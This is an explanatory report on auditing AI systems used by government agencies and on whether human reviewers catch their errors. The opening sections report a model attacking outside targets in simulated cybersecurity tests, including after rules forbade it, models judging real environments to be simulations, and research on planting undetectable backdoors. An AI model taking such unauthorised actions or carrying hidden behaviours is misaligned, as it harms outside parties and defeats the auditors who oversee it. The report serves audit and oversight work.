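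Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges whose rules didn't mention the internet, and in 60 of 499 runs it took malicious actions against outside targets. Its chain of thought often included the possibility that the whole environment might be a simulation. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that the targets weren't real, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described real environments as simulated before they overstepped their limits.

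More realistic tests make it less likely that a model will show awareness of being tested. OpenAI reran 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, with an AI model simulating the tools. Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of these runs, far less often than in Apollo's tests. When OpenAI left out every task where Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, so openly stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement.

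A benefits agency could rerun closed cases in the same way. It could also add invented claims to the normal queue, in the same format as real ones, as long as staff removed them before anyone was paid.

### A limit on what testing can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a behaviour that no efficient test can detect. An efficient test is one whose running time stays manageable as models grow. For some simple kinds of model, the result holds even when the tester has all the weights and training data. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank could confirm that the model is accurate for its customers and never learn that the company can get any application it likes approved.

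This proof shows what a supplier could do, not that any supplier has done it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) adds a limit. If an attacker plants a behaviour only through the labels on training examples, an auditor with full access to the model can work out what triggers it. The auditor needs no more labelled examples than the attacker used, but some of them must be inputs that trigger the behaviour. According to Kaneko, these come in practice from adversarial testing or from analysis after an incident. The result is therefore more useful to investigators who have already seen the behaviour than to an auditor who has found nothing.

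### Checks on training and suppliers

Because tests can't rule out a hidden behaviour, an agency also needs evidence about how the supplier made the model. If the supplier has customised an existing model, the agency can ask for the original version, the data used to customise it and a record of who could change either. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research in which an AI agent compared a model's internal activity before and after extra training. The agent identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than agents that could only ask the model questions.

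A bug found during the AuditBench project shows why access to training data matters. The researchers searched their transcripts for behaviour they hadn't planted and found that some models were inventing replies from the user. This happened in 20.3 per cent of the transcripts they sampled, almost all from models with one kind of training. They traced it to a bug that, in an average of 11.2 per cent of the training examples, had put a user's message where the model's answer should have been. After they corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3 to 0.6 per cent. A buyer without the training data could have noticed the invented replies but would have struggled to find the cause.

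Checking the data is much less practical for a general-purpose model, which learns from more text than anyone can read. A supplier could instead prove cryptographically that it followed an agreed training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that such a proof would have to cover every training input, not only the data, and would take considerably more work than the training itself. This approach suits a buyer who specifies the procedure and pays only for computing power. Agencies usually buy the supplier's expertise as well, and the researchers don't resolve that harder case. They also show that a little further training may not remove a planted behaviour.

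### Several audits, shared incidents and narrow uses

A second auditor can find what the first one missed. OpenAI tested whether Astra would attack computers outside its assigned task and found no attempts, but the AI Security Institute ran a different test of a similar tendency and found the 60 cases described above.

Repeating the same audit helps less. If each audit had an independent 22 per cent chance of finding a behaviour, roughly the average for the hardest AuditBench models, the chance that at least one of five would find it is

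1 − (1 − 0.22)⁵ = 71 per cent

But if that average came from a method that always found the same 22 per cent of behaviours and never the rest, five audits would find no more than a single audit. Auditors should therefore use different methods. In AuditBench, the agent with Petri's results identified a tendency to agree with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the agent with chat alone. For a model that withheld information to protect animals, the agent with chat alone did better, identifying the behaviour in 60 runs, compared with 37 for the agent with Petri's results.

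Some behaviours are so rare that they will appear only in use. If a model goes wrong in one case in 100,000, an agency that handles 50,000 cases a year has a 39 per cent chance of meeting the fault each year. Ten such agencies that share their incident reports have a more than 99 per cent chance, provided someone recognises the fault. The reports should include the inputs, because Kaneko's method needs them as examples. Incidents can also change a developer's assessment of risk. In 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

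An agency can also limit the damage from a behaviour that everyone has missed. In the bids example, staff could remove the companies' names before the model reads the bids, and have it extract prices and delivery dates instead of recommending a winner. The model could then favour a company only if it recognised the company from the rest of the bid. Written instructions help but are less reliable than technical limits, such as giving the model's account no network access. After the AI Security Institute changed its challenge rules to explicitly forbid internet use, Astra still broke them in 2 of 500 runs.

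### What a clean result justifies

How much a clean audit should reassure an agency depends on how often the auditors would have found a behaviour that was there. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a hidden behaviour of the kind they are looking for, and d the chance that they would find it. If they never raise false alarms, the probability after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + 1 − p]

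Suppose the agency starts with a 2 per cent probability that the model hides a behaviour. If the auditors would find 58 per cent of such behaviours, as the agent did with its best tool, a clean result lowers the probability to about 0.9 per cent. If they would find only 22 per cent, it falls only to about 1.6 per cent. The 2 per cent is a guess, and nobody has a better estimate for most models.

The agency can estimate d, the rate at which auditors find hidden behaviours, by running its own auditing game. It would give the auditors a set of models similar to the one it plans to use, with behaviours planted in some of them, and not tell the auditors which ones. It could use the clean models to measure how often the auditors raise false alarms. If the auditors found 11 of 20 planted behaviours, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their success rate would run from about 32 to 77 per cent.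 Real hidden behaviours might still be harder to find than planted ones.

An agency could then defend a statement such as "Two teams, one with access to the model's weights, tested this version for favouritism towards 12 named companies and five states, in the kinds of case we handle. They found none. In an earlier blind trial, the same teams found 11 of 20 planted behaviours." It could not defend the claim that the model has no hidden loyalties. OpenAI added a similar caution to its Astra system card six days after publishing it, stating that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

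## Does a human reviewer catch the system's errors?

A system that has passed its audits can still be wrong about a particular person, and agencies often rely on the official who makes the final decision to catch the error. Many laws require this human review, partly because an official can weigh facts that the system has no field for. For example, a model may flag a tenant for late rent when the file shows that she was in hospital.

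To catch the system's errors, a reviewer needs time to read the file, information beyond the system's output, and the authority to overrule the system. They also need to know when the system tends to be wrong, which is hard to learn if nobody tells them how their earlier cases turned out.

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, officials miss a problem because the system raised no alert. In an error of commission, they follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but notes that the size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, by rejecting advice that is better than their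 own judgement.

### Does oversight make bad tools look safe?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasise the official's discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement.

Green argues that none of these approaches protects people reliably. An agency can get around the first by having someone approve every output. Giving people discretion to overrule the system fails because they are bad at telling which recommendations are wrong. For example, police in London judged face recognition matches correct at three times the true rate, and US judges have often overruled recommendations to release defendants. None of the seven stricter policies defines "meaningful". Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate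 it, and explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more.

He also sees a contradiction in the reviewer's job. Agencies adopt a system because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

Green concludes that these policies make flawed tools look safe and shift the blame for their errors onto junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face recognition match, the suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators. Yet the chief acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green wants agencies to show that their proposed oversight works, and to get public approval, before they adopt a tool.

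Human oversight sometimes does work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined Allegheny County's child welfare hotline, where a technical fault had made the screening tool show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even when overruling one required a supervisor's approval. Green cites this study but considers it an exception.

An article in The Parliament Magazine acknowledges that oversight often fails. In its authors' experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article calls for the EU to require tests of human oversight. Green's position is similar, since he also asks for evidence and does not want to leave decisions to machines.

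His point about blame depends less on such experiments, because he argues that even a reliable reviewer would make it easier for an agency's leaders to avoid responsibility for choosing a bad tool. The Detroit case shows that this can happen, but a few cases aren't enough to tell how common it is.

### Judges with and without a risk score

The best evidence on real decisions comes from randomised trials in US courts. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. The assessment comes with a recommendation either to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff gave the judge the assessment only if the case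 number was even. Across 1,891 cases, providing the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what the defendants did afterwards.

Staff calculated the recommendation in every case, so *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) could also compare the recommendations with decisions by judges who had not seen them.

| | Judge had not seen the recommendation | Judge had seen it |
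|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the tool's recommendation reduced the share of cases in which judges disagreed with it from 30 per cent to about a quarter, and did not change the share of decisions that were wrong. An auditor who had only the last column would see just the second figure, and might take it as a sign of careful review.

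The judge still made fewer errors in predicting missed court dates and violent crime than the tool would have made alone. The tool's additional errors would have come mainly from recommending cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model in the judge's place also did worse. In this county, the judge protected defendants from the tool's errors, but the court would have done about as well without the tool. That supports Green's demand for evidence before adoption more than his view that people can't provide oversight.

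Judges in Utah disagreed with the same tool much more. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,855 cases from a second trial, in which judges decided from the file without a hearing. The tool recommended release but the judge required cash bail in 52.7 per cent of all cases when judges could not see the recommendation, and in 46.1 per cent when they could. Of the people the tool recommended releasing, judges released about 20 per cent when they could not see its advice and 28 per cent when they could.

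These figures don't show whether the judges or the tool were right, because nobody knows what the people who had to post bail would have done without it. Even a correct prediction wouldn't show that the decision was right, because the tool estimates what a person will do if released, while bail prevents a crime only if it changes what the person does. The public gains nothing from bail if the person would reoffend either way or would never reoffend. Before counting a reviewer's errors, an auditor therefore has to decide whether an error means a wrong prediction or an unhelpful decision.

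### Following advice selectively

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, found no evidence that judges rely too heavily on algorithms. Judges often overrule them, and in Virginia the influence of sentencing recommendations declined over time. But when Virginia judges departed from the recommendations, their decisions depended partly on race and gave Black defendants longer sentences.

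Some judges overrule algorithms well. The review describes a study of 62 judges in which a minority outperformed the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. The judges had more information than the system, but it helped only those who knew which parts of it mattered.

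The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how reviewers respond to a discriminatory system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do sums and play a game that measured how much borrowed money they would pay back, then trained AI models to predict the results. Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one person from each of 12 pairs of these people, as if hiring or lending, and earned money based on how well their choices performed.

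About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned that the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

Participants were equally likely to follow the fair AI and the generic one, and they followed neither closely. Even when the AI graded one candidate two points higher, they chose that candidate only about 55 per cent of the time. Without AI, participants slightly favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic one they favoured men. Reviewers can therefore be influenced by a system's bias even if they often reject its advice. The fair AI did not remove the bias over nationality.

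In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals described putting their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to overrule the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The participants were private-sector staff in an online experiment, so government officials might behave differently.

Gaudeul and colleagues cite earlier Dutch experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc that did include officials. Participants made a decision about teachers using a prediction of the teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert. In the second, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor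 performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and this time no selective use of the advice. It took place soon after a Dutch scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. The result may therefore not last. Officials at the Dutch student finance agency, who chose which students to visit from a scored list, added more bias than the scores did.

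### Officials and language models

Unlike a risk score, which is just a number, a language model can support a wrong answer with a fluent explanation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that such explanations make advice seem more credible.

*Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026), written for the research group AlgorithmWatch, collects evidence on how people in government use chatbots. For example, a study by Lithuania's public broadcaster indicates that ministers use them to organise their ideas. This doesn't show how often they notice a wrong answer, and the closest experiments tested other people.

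In a study by French and Italian universities, AI advice that was often wrong lowered participants' accuracy from 27 to 9 per cent and raised their confidence from 30 to 76 per cent (The Next Web, *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*). The share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44 to 3 per cent, and paying people for correct answers barely helped. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted a chatbot more did better when its first answer was right and worse when that answer was wrong.

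If a model leaves a doctor's letter out of its summary of a benefit claim, an official who reads only the summary cannot notice the omission. Reading the whole file would reveal it but would take the time the summary was meant to save. An agency could compromise by having officials read a random selection of files in full, without seeing the summary first.

### Why override rates mislead

Staff overrides don't prove that human review reduces errors, although agencies often defend a system by pointing out that staff can overrule it and sometimes do. Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations and 500 are wrong. If reviewers change 300 of the 10,000, fixing 150 errors and creating 150 new ones, 500 decisions are still wrong.

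Three offices could have the same override rate of 3 per cent and very different results.

| Office | Errors corrected | Errors created | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 270 | 30 | 260 |
| B | 150 | 150 | 500 |
| C | 30 | 270 | 740 |

An override rate alone therefore doesn't show whether oversight works. Green notes that some European and British guidance treats decisions as fully automated if staff agree with the algorithm too often. Setting a minimum override rate could even do harm, because staff could meet it by changing recommendations at random, and in this example 95 per cent of those changes would be mistakes.

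Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that reviewers correct, and f the share of right ones that they wrongly change. Review reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > f × (1 − e)

When 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong, review reduces the number of errors only if c, the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer corrects, is more than 19 times f, the share of correct ones the reviewer changes. In 10,000 cases, a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the errors but also changes 5 per cent of the correct recommendations would fix 300 decisions and spoil 475, raising the number of wrong decisions from 500 to 675. Reviewing an accurate system is difficult because there are so many correct recommendations to spoil. The formula treats all errors as equally bad, so an agency that considers a wrongful refusal worse than a wrongful payment should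 weight them differently.

To estimate c and f, the auditor can have experienced officials decide a sample of cases again, without seeing the system's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. The sample must include recommendations that reviewers accepted, because these contain the errors they missed. In office B, 350 of the 9,700 accepted recommendations are wrong. If the auditor rechecked 1,000 accepted recommendations and found 36 errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the total number of missed errors would run from about 250 to 480.

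### Time, planted errors and appeals

Time per case can show that a review was inadequate, but not that it was good. If an official approves 84 cases in a seven-hour day, each gets five minutes on average. If the files take 12 minutes to read, the official can't have read most of them. Logs of which documents the official opened are better evidence, although someone can open a document without reading it. Auditors should also look at how the times vary, since the average could be reasonable even if hundreds of approvals took only a few seconds each.

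An auditor can directly measure what reviewers catch by adding invented cases with wrong recommendations to the normal queue and removing them before they affect anyone. If reviewers catch 24 of 60, their catch rate is 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 29 to 53. The auditor should also plant cases with correct recommendations, or a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Planted errors should be about as subtle and as rare as real ones, because reviewers who see an obvious mistake every hour will be more alert than usual.

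The same method can show whether reviewers correct errors less often for some groups. The auditor could plant 200 wrong fraud flags, giving half the invented claimants names common among an ethnic minority and the other half names common among the majority. If reviewers overturned 50 of the 100 flags on majority names but only 30 of the 100 on minority names, a gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in 250. The overall catch rate of 40 per cent would not show this difference.

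Appeals provide evidence about real cases, but only from people who complain. Green objects that a right to later review puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, who may lack the knowledge or money to exercise that right. People who wrongly receive a benefit have no reason to appeal.

The share of appeals that succeed is also a poor estimate of the error rate. Imagine that an agency refuses 2,000 claims, 400 of them wrongly. Forty of the people it wrongly refused appeal and win, while 40 others appeal and lose. Half of the appeals succeed, although only 20 per cent of the refusals were wrong. If the agency made appealing so difficult that only four people in each group tried, successful appeals would fall from 40 to four, but the success rate would still be 50 per cent and 400 refusals would still be wrong.

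Auditors can learn more from reading the successful appeals than from counting them. If the deciding evidence was already in the file, the reviewer missed it. If the claimant supplied it later, the auditor can ask why the agency hadn't requested it. And if 30 of the 40 successful appeals involve the same fault, such as an employer's late report of earnings, the agency can search its records for other cases with that fault and reopen them, whether or not the claimants appealed.
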